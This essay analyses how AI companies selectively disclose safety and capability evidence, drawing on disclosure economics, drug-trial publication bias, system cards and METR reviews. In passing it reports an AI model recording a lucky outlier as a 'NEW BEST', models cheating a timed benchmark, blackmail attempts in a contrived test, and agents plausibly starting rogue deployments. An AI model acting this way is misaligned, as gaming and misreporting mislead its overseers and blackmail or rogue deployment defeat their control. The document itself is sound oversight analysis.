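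In Dye's model, by contrast, a company with better-than-average evidence always publishes it. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad news when disclosure is costly, as in Verrecchia's model, because the company may be withholding middling or even fairly good news. Smith suggests using Verrecchia's model when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's when disclosure costs little but outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to disclose. Drug trials fit Dye's model because investors can't predict when results will arrive.

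According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia showed that, for a given cost of disclosure, companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it harms them more. An AI company can therefore more easily stay silent about an ambiguous alignment test than about a decisive one. That is unfortunate for forecasters, because much alignment evidence is ambiguous.

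A company also has less reason to publish if its audience doesn't care much about safety. Suppose the company gains *k* times the safety score the public gives it, and publishing costs a fixed amount *C*. The threshold for publishing becomes 2*C*/*k*, so halving the audience's interest has the same effect as doubling the cost. Customers who choose a model for its price and coding ability put little pressure on a silent developer, even if they correctly guess why it is silent.

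### Whether readers are sceptical enough

All this assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested that assumption in laboratory experiments. In their game, a sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then acted. Under unravelling, nearly all senders should reveal what they know.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many of them weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback, so withholding was a sensible strategy for senders.

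A minority of naive readers is enough to stop unravelling before it is complete. This example uses the earlier scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that every company holds evidence, that everyone knows this, and that disclosure is free. Companies that score below a threshold *T* stay silent. A fraction *n* of the audience naively gives them a score of 0.5, and the rest correctly give them *T*/2. If companies care about their average score across the whole audience, then *T* = *n*/(1 + *n*). When half the audience is naive, the bottom third of companies stay silent. Their true average score is 1/6, a third of what the naive half gives them.

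Assuming the worst every time a company is silent isn't a good remedy. The table below compares three readers in the earlier example, where the company tests 90% of its models and publishes only good results. Of the thousand models in the comparison, 48 cause serious harm. The last column gives the root-mean-square gap between each reader's forecasts and the company's own. The company gives each untested model a 4.8% chance of causing serious harm.

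| Reader | Risk assigned after silence | Harms expected | Typical gap from insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4.8% | 25 | 7.6 points |
| Correctly sceptical | 17% | 48 | 5.5 points |
| Assumes every silence hides a bad result | 30% | 73 | 8.0 points |

If the company published nothing, and readers knew it, the gap would also be 8.0 points. Selective disclosure therefore helps the correctly sceptical reader a good deal but barely helps the naive reader. The reader who assumes that every silence means a bad result gains nothing overall from the published results, because large errors about untested models cancel the benefit.

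Even the correctly sceptical reader can't tell models with a bad result from models that nobody has tested, and has to give both 17%.

The best field evidence comes from American streetcar companies in the 1890s, when no law required them to report their earnings. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, the main source of financial news at the time, began a quarterly supplement covering nearly all of them. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) uses data from the first eight issues. About 75% of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first issue, and almost all did by the eighth, in November 1896.

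The companies also came forward in roughly the order the theory predicts. Bourveau et al. ranked them by earnings relative to invested capital, as reported in the eighth issue. The average quality of the companies that remained silent fell steadily, because the better ones kept coming forward.

Bourveau and colleagues attribute the delay to companies that hadn't thought far enough ahead. In their model, a company that reasons one step ahead assumes that others disclose at random, so it publishes only if it is above average (above 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1). A company that reasons two steps ahead realises that the above-average companies will publish, so it publishes unless it is well below average (below 0.25). The estimates suggest that companies reasoned further ahead in later issues, and the finding holds when the model allows for disclosure costs, competition and the need to raise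 money. The economists acknowledge that other models of learning might fit the data just as well.

The streetcar case is encouraging evidence for unravelling, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Everyone knew that each company knew its own earnings. Local rivals could already judge how busy the streetcars were, so publishing earnings told them little. Investors had money at stake and could compare earnings across companies, and the process repeated every three months.

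Readers of AI companies' documents have few of these advantages. They rarely find out what a silent company was hiding, and the worst harms are so rare that years without one are little evidence that trust was justified. The laboratory result suggests that people in this position will be too trusting. An article on VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI, that would mean at least telling the public which tests a developer could be expected to have run.

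### Silence from AI companies

Whether the public knows that evidence exists varies by company and by kind of evidence. The leading American developers describe the dangerous-capability tests they intend to run, so outsiders can be fairly sure they have results for a new flagship model. If a developer doesn't publish those results, Verrecchia's model fits better than Dye's, and the likely explanations are cost, secrecy or bad news. Dye's model fits DeepSeek's V3.2, which the company apparently released without any safety testing. It also fits incidents at any developer that hasn't searched its logs.

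A developer may skip a system card because the results were bad, it didn't run the tests, it was in a hurry to release, or the card would help its rivals. Any of these reasons could explain the missing and late cards of 2025. Haste is a plausible explanation for Google's and xAI's late cards, and OpenAI gave an innocent reason for never publishing one for GPT-4.1.

Those gaps were weaker evidence of trouble than the same gaps would be now. Several leading developers were releasing models without cards, so a missing card was little evidence about any one model. Launch-day cards have since become normal at those companies, and a missing one would stand out. By the formula above, if a company goes from silence about half its models to silence about one in eight, the estimated risk from a model it is silent about rises from about 8% to about 24%, even though its models are no more dangerous than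 before.

Chinese developers are at the other extreme. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 models, or 95%. With the numbers from the example, silence about one of these models would raise its estimated risk only from 4.8% to about 5%, even if the companies had withheld every bad result. Reading silence as a sign that a particular Chinese model had failed its tests would nearly always be an overreaction.

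The calculation takes the 4.8% as given, so it doesn't show that the models are safe. A developer that seldom tests its models is less likely to find and fix their faults. If a developer is silent about nearly all its models, that is a reason to worry more about its practices in general, but it doesn't help anyone tell which models are dangerous.

Some companies also publish bad news that they apparently could have kept quiet. Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 often attempted blackmail in a contrived test is hard to explain if developers care only about looking safe on release day. Similarly, Smith cites research showing that standard models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers in other businesses forecast bad earnings, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. AI companies have both motives, and those that want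 to influence regulation also have a reason to show that the risks are real.

A record of candour should make readers less suspicious of a company's silence. Suppose the company in the example still tests 90% of its models but now publishes half of its bad results. Silence then covers 100 untested models and only 45 with bad results, and the risk a reader should infer from silence falls from 17% to about 13%. But outsiders would struggle to know that the company publishes half, because they can't count the bad results it withholds. A company could also build a reputation for candour by publishing embarrassing findings that don't threaten a release.

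Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle to disclosure for AI than it was for streetcars. A detailed account of a safety test may reveal how a company trained its model or what its next one can do. Outsiders usually can't check claims about an unreleased model, so even a company with excellent results may doubt that publishing them would persuade anyone. Both problems weaken the pressure on other companies to publish, because unravelling starts with the companies that have the best results.

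For capability tests, readers often don't know which result a company would want to hide. A high score on automating AI research appeals to investors and customers, but it also shows competitors what is possible and may alarm regulators. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes another party more likely to harm the firm. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm publishes moderate results and withholds both the bad and the very good. Google DeepMind is reportedly wary of publishing papers that might help rivals or make Gemini look bad, which would have a similar effect.

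A firm's motive to withhold good news depends partly on how its rivals are likely to react. Smith also describes work by Darrough and Stoughton on a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. If the competitor will probably enter anyway, the firm loses little by publishing good news. The leading AI developers already compete as hard as they can, so a rival's high score may not change their plans much. They would learn more from the method behind the score, so a developer might advertise an impressive score without explaining how it was achieved.

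When companies withhold both very low and very high scores, silence is no longer bad news on average, but it still leaves readers less certain. Suppose capability scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and companies withhold every score below 0.2 or above 0.8. The withheld scores average 0.5, the same as all scores, but their standard deviation is 0.40, compared with 0.29 for all scores. In this case, a forecaster who hears nothing about a company's unreleased model should keep the same central estimate but give more weight to both extremes, including the possibility that the model is far more capable than anything the public has seen.

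## Choosing which tests to run and which results to report

A company can mislead the public while publishing only true statements, because it decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model in each one, what counts as a pass, and which results to report.

### The best of several results

Suppose a model's true score on a risk test is 30 out of 100, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a company runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, it will report about 24 on average. The lowest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true score, compared with 0.56 for the lowest of two runs and 1.87 for the lowest of twenty.

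Reporting only the lowest score does little harm to readers who know that it is the lowest and how many runs there were. If they know that 24 was the lowest of five runs, they can add 5.8 points back. Their estimate then has a typical error of about 3.3 points, which is better than a single run would give but worse than the 2.2 points from averaging all five. Readers who don't know the number of runs can't make this correction. A reported score of 24 suggests a true score of 24 if the company ran the test once, but about 33 if it ran the test twenty times.

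AI models can also report results selectively. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, with examples of the model's failings as a researcher. In one, a user asked it to make some code run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a real outlier of 7.473 as a "NEW BEST", even though the code was no faster.

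### Selective publication in drug trials

The best measurement of how far selective reporting can distort a body of evidence comes from medicine. To get a new drug approved, companies must report the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials of it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can compare the FDA's files with the published literature. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

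| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Unpublished trials and favourable write-ups contributed about equally to the gap. If the journals had described all 51 published trials accurately, 73% of them would have looked positive.

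The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did, with a range from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The study couldn't determine whether the companies had failed to submit papers or the journals had rejected them. A developer doesn't need a journal's approval to publish a system card, so if results are missing from one, the developer left them out.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* shows how companies and researchers turned negative trials into positive papers. It covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. The papers on ten negative trials left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five papers reported the negative result but concluded in the abstract that the drug worked.

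Reporting improved after medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005 and a 2007 US law made companies report results. In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Papers reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs. The published literature overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones. That was still about a fifth of their true effect, which was small at 0.24. Both positive trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, appeared in journals, but none of its five negative trials did.

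AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so nobody can count the missing results in the same way. The antidepressant figures are only a rough guide to how large the distortion might be. Drug trials have a protocol and a main outcome fixed in advance, so drug companies have less room to choose than AI developers do. But anyone can test a released AI model, whereas a doctor can't easily repeat a drug trial.

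### Estimating the selection without the missing results

If researchers know how strongly publication depends on results, they can correct for it. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a study with result *x* is published. For a given true effect, the published results then follow

density of published results at *x* = density of all results at *x* × *p*(*x*) / average of *p*

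"Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias," by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy, gives the example of a journal that publishes every statistically significant result but only a tenth of the others. The published results then tend to exaggerate the true effect. If we know how likely each kind of result is to be published, the paper's method can produce a corrected estimate for each study that is as likely to be too high as too low.

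Finding *p* without seeing the unpublished studies is harder. One of their methods uses replications. If nobody selected results, an original study would find *a* and its replication *b* as often as the other way round. Any imbalance must come from selection, and the ratio of the two frequencies equals *p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*). Suppose outsiders repeat many published AI risk tests. In 30 cases the company found a low risk and the outsiders a high one, and in three cases the reverse. Low-risk results were then ten times as likely to be published as high-risk ones.

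The other method needs only the published results and their margins of error. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise studies with extra noise added. Departures from that pattern reveal *p* if precise and imprecise studies examine effects of similar size.

In experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In studies of how minimum wages affect employment, they estimated that findings of significant job losses were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant results. In studies of whether deworming makes children heavier, selection appeared to favour insignificant results, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no selection. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that selection always works in the same direction.

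Applying the replication method to AI would require outsiders to repeat many company tests on the same version of each model, with the same procedure, and to publish whatever they found. Some independent testing exists. *How good is Mythos?* reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview through a simulated network attack, and that the model completed all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. But each model gets only a few such tests, and outside testers often use their own tasks or procedures. If they are also better than the company at drawing out a model's full ability, their higher scores could be mistaken for evidence that the company had selected its results.

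The second method would be no easier to use, because it needs comparable tests with margins of error, and AI companies keep changing both their tests and their models. A public register of planned tests would be more practical. Readers could use it to see that results were missing, though not what those results were.

### Designing the test

Even a company that must publish every result can gain by choosing which tests to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses what to investigate, but must report the outcome honestly.

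If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge then sees a 50% chance that each of these 60 is guilty and convicts them all. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and makes no mistake in reasoning.

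The earlier example, with 900 models at a 2% risk of serious harm and 100 at 30%, works the same way. Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the risk is at most 3%, and the company designs the test. The test that gets the most models released passes all 900 safer models and a third of the dangerous ones. The average risk among the models that pass is then exactly 3%, so the regulator allows about 933 releases, compared with 900 under a perfect test. The expected number of serious harms from released models rises from 18 to 28. The regulator's forecast is still calibrated, but the company has reduced its resolution to get more models released.

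A company has even less reason to design an informative test if it can release its models by default. The regulator in the earlier example, who steps in only above 10%, would not step in without information. An informative test could only hurt the company, so it would do best to run no test or one that every model passes.

The prosecutor's example assumes that the judge can see how the investigation works. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who choose a test in private, and buyers who learn which test it was only if the seller publishes the result. Some tests produce no usable result, so a seller who fails can pretend that this happened. Sellers end up choosing the test that gives buyers the lowest opinion of a seller who publishes nothing. If buyers expected a different test, a seller could secretly switch to this one, then publish a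 good result or stay silent after a bad one and be judged too leniently.

Such tests are good at identifying the worst products. But a pass or fail result serves the seller as well as a detailed score, and sellers set the pass mark too low. On the earlier safety scale from 0 to 1, if a test gives a usable result 90% of the time, the company sets the pass mark at 0.24, which is also the lowest score a company would publish in Dye's model when 90% of companies hold evidence. About three-quarters of the AI models with a usable result pass, and the public learns only that their average safety is 0.62. A pass mark slightly above 0.5 would reduce the public's typical error most. If the test gives a usable result 99% of the time, the company's preferred pass mark falls to 0.09, and nearly every AI model passes.

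DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more accurate by setting a minimum standard. They also find that sellers who already have good news about their product may choose a harder test to prove it. A developer's choice of a difficult test is therefore some evidence in its favour, even before the result is known.

### Reasons not to test

Requiring a company to publish what it knows can discourage it from learning more. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can keep bad news to itself, as in Dye's model. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, which makes the information less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms pay for it.

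An example on the scale from 0 to 1 shows how large this effect could be. Suppose companies care only about how safe the public thinks they are, and three in four run a voluntary test. The public rates companies that publish no result at 1/3. A company that runs the test can expect a rating of 5/9, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Running the test therefore raises its expected rating by about 0.22. If companies had to publish every result, a company could expect a rating of 0.5 whether or not it ran the test, so it would gain nothing by testing.

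In practice, testing would still have some value. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model gain from testing because they can adjust their prices to what they learn. AI companies need many tests to build and sell their models, and would run them under any rule. The incentive to avoid testing matters most for tests whose only use is to find a danger, such as a search of old logs for incidents.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, considered the case in which testing is free. A company then can't plausibly say it skipped testing because of the cost. If it may keep results private and publishes none, readers will suspect that it tested the product and got bad results, which pushes it to test and publish. A duty to disclose removes that suspicion, because a company that reports no results must have none, so the company can choose not to test.

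Less testing isn't always a loss. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) shows that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather more information than is worthwhile for society, and that mandatory disclosure is better when the seller gathers it. Part of what a seller gains by testing comes at the expense of other sellers, who look worse by comparison. But this result requires that sellers and buyers start with the same knowledge. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome when owners start out knowing more, as AI companies clearly do.

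Polinsky and Shavell say either rule can be better for society. The problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing as well as disclosure, but regulators don't know enough to do that. US rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one. A required list of AI tests would have similar gaps, especially for new dangers that nobody had thought to list.

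### What AI companies' evaluation reports leave unexplained

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticizes how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. According to the post, the companies often reported that a model scored well on tests of dangerous capabilities, then concluded that it was safe without explaining why.

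For example, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. The model did so well on one that the test was close to useless, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't say which results would have shown that they could already do so. Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones mattered for its decision. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a test had an easy pass mark, a hard one or none.

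The post also criticised elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's newer model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in its own test, so the score depended far more on who ran the test than on which model they used. Meta had used weak elicitation on some cybersecurity tests, and outside researchers raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%.

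Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. This is a way of reporting the best of several results, but it can be the more honest choice here. A model with a 15% chance of solving a task has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Companies should report both figures, because 73% better measures what the model lets a user do if they can easily tell which attempt worked, while 15% is better if checking is slow or a failed attempt does damage.

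The post acknowledges that its elicitation examples are cherry-picked, because public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples are better evidence that the companies' arguments were incomplete than that their conclusions were wrong. Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities even with better elicitation, and Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, though it didn't explain the difference. One commenter dismissed the reports as a show of concern for the public and shareholders, but added that outsiders can check many of the findings on released models. Such checks limit how much, and for how long, a company can understate a model's abilities.

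Companies can also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do if someone removed or bypassed them, while testing with them shows whether they work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of the two. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported tests of versions that rarely refused requests, and Google reported only results with safeguards on. Meta gave a single vague sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

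Bowen and colleagues tested four models to show why both knowledge tests and refusal tests matter. They asked questions about hazardous chemistry that were harmless enough to get past the models' filters, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a refusal rate similar to o1's but scored much lower on the knowledge test, so neither test alone could distinguish all three models.

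Anthropic's reports have since improved on both points. In June 2026, Anthropic described results for Mythos 5 and for Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On cyber tasks, Fable 5's classifiers passed requests to an older model, so Fable 5 performed about as well as the older model.

The April card for Mythos Preview also gives clear thresholds for several tests of AI research ability, expressed as hours of skilled human work. In one test, the model had to speed up the training of a language model. A speed-up of more than four times counts as four to eight hours of work, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. Anthropic excluded runs in which the model had cheated, for example by moving the work to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover.

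However, these thresholds now play little part in Anthropic's decisions. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, and Anthropic said that it hadn't used the results for its formal decision. It concluded that the model couldn't replace its research staff mainly from a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, informed by daily use of the model. The company acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. The judgement may well have been right, but Anthropic stopped relying on the thresholds just as outsiders became able to compare results against them.

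### The Mythos productivity survey

Outsiders can learn little from some accurate figures, such as a survey result in the same card. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. The card did not include the question's wording or the number of respondents. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that it matched the company's own experience, but estimated that overall AI progress had sped up by less than 2×. It thought the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to speed up progress by 2×.

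Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that "productivity uplift" could mean at least four things. It could mean that AI was as useful as making every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI was as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided. Staff might have meant that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even if they did some of those tasks only because AI made them easy. Or they might have meant the share of the work that AI did.

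Redwood Research's rough guess for the first meaning was about 1.55×. If the true figure were 4×, the essay's author would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. Readers who interpreted the same published number differently could therefore reach forecasts almost three years apart.

The essay also gives a formula for estimating how staff speed affects AI progress. If staff work *L* times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of *L*^0.55. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and a third from larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓. The exponent is uncertain, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

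| How much faster staff work | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.1× |
| 40× | 2.3× | 5.4× | 9.2× |

Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40× fits this formula only if the exponent is about 0.25, slightly below Redwood Research's range. Anthropic may believe that a shortage of computing power slows research more than Redwood Research thinks it does. Or it may not have meant that staff worked four times as fast in the first sense. The two explanations imply very different things about how close the company was to its threshold, but an outsider couldn't tell from the card which was right.

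Other figures suggest that 4× overstated the real speed-up. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, though that was before Mythos. A survey by METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased the value of people's work, rather than its speed. Respondents estimated 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The reported figure also depends on the choice of average. In an earlier Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.6, the answers of 16 staff had a mean of about 2.5× and a median of 2×.

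Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller than people had first thought, or different. It noted that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias, since nobody had looked as hard for contributions that staff had overlooked. In a separate survey, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as had happened with the previous model. That may be right, but if a company questions only the people who gave alarming answers, the result can only become less alarming.

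After the criticism, Anthropic published more about the survey in its card for Claude Opus 4.7. Redwood Research had asked for the exact question and a precise statement of senior staff's views, and suggested that a third party could run the same survey at several companies. None of these steps would require a company to reveal how it trains its models.

### Looking safe and looking powerful

An AI company benefits from appearing safe, but also from appearing to have the most capable models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview led the best competitor in 17 of 18 comparisons, by a median of 13.1 points, according to R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026). Anthropic had run the tests on its own model and chosen which ones to publish. When it released Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos card, it included a chart in which the new model trailed Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic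 releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. Anthropic was conceding that the model it was selling was weaker, but it was also showing investors and customers that it had a better one.

A warning about danger can also promote a product. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, which is both alarming and an impressive claim about its product. When the research group Epoch AI examined whether the claims were overhyped, it distinguished finding flaws from turning them into working attacks. A model can improve much more at one than at the other, but readers who see a headline about "cyber capabilities" may assume large gains in both.

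Some alarming disclosures have no obvious commercial use. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated its August decision to raise its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Customers don't pay more for a model because it is harder to control, so disclosures like this are better evidence of candour than a warning that a model is extremely powerful.

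The likely direction of the error therefore depends on the kind of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | How the published record probably errs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores used in marketing | Models look too capable | Companies choose the benchmarks and comparisons |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Models look too weak | Weak elicitation and low or missing pass marks |
| Alignment and safeguards | Models look too safe | Failures hurt sales and may delay a release |
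| Incidents | Too few appear | Companies can't report what they haven't looked for |
| Effect of AI on research speed | Unclear | A high figure impresses investors but may trigger stricter safety rules |

These errors partly offset each other in a forecast of catastrophic harm, because exaggerated capabilities make the risk look higher and flattering safety results make it look lower. They don't in a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, because hype makes the date look earlier, while weak elicitation makes it look later only for the skills that companies test because they could be dangerous. Errors about capabilities tend to shrink after a release, when outsiders can run their own tests, but errors about incidents and research speed can last much longer because the evidence that would correct them stays inside the company.

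## What outside evaluators with inside access can pass on

AI companies sometimes show outside evaluators unpublished evidence. The evaluators then write a public report, so readers can learn something from the evidence without seeing it. How much readers learn depends on what the company shows the evaluators, what it lets them publish, and what the evaluators decide to leave out.

The best-documented cases involve METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they sell model use).

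### The Frontier Risk Report

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their best models and to non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which non-public facts METR could use, METR wrote the public Frontier Risk Report.

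The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without a public announcement until it had approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading its private report, the public wouldn't know. All four named companies stayed, but the option to withdraw quietly limits what readers can infer about the rest of the industry.

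The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgement subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected the text. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR wrote that it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions to protect these relationships. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

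All these concessions tend to make the report milder and less specific. They probably didn't change the main conclusion, which was unfavorable to the companies. METR judged that agents inside them could plausibly start small rogue deployments. It also stood by its claims and said that, except where noted, the report omitted nothing important to its conclusions. The lack of comparisons between companies may be a bigger loss for forecasters, because even an accurate average for the four wouldn't show which one to worry about.

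The conclusion was also likely to become outdated quickly. METR expected that, over the following months, agents would become substantially better at making rogue deployments robust, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### The February risk report

METR has also reviewed individual documents, which takes less work. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also sent more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report, which Anthropic answered.

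METR used this material again when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, an error that matters more in a small survey. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before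 it automated research completely, a possibility the February argument had not covered.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Although METR had seen private material, outsiders could weigh these two reasons for themselves. METR also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

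METR published two versions of the review. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated one covers changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public version. METR sensibly recommended the original. If a company corrects its document before the public reads the criticism, the review will seem unfounded, and readers will learn less about how carefully the company originally reasoned.

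### The factor of two

By August, the main question had become how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its early-warning threshold uses the same figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) described this much as a casual reader would have understood it, reporting that research was significantly faster but that the company didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

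According to the consultant Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Brinsa quotes it as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

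| Version | Speed-up | Had it reached 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significantly faster | Not yet |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just below 2, more likely too high than too low | Plausibly |
| METR on the private report, November | 1.97 on one leading indicator | Plausibly, for the models of mid-July |

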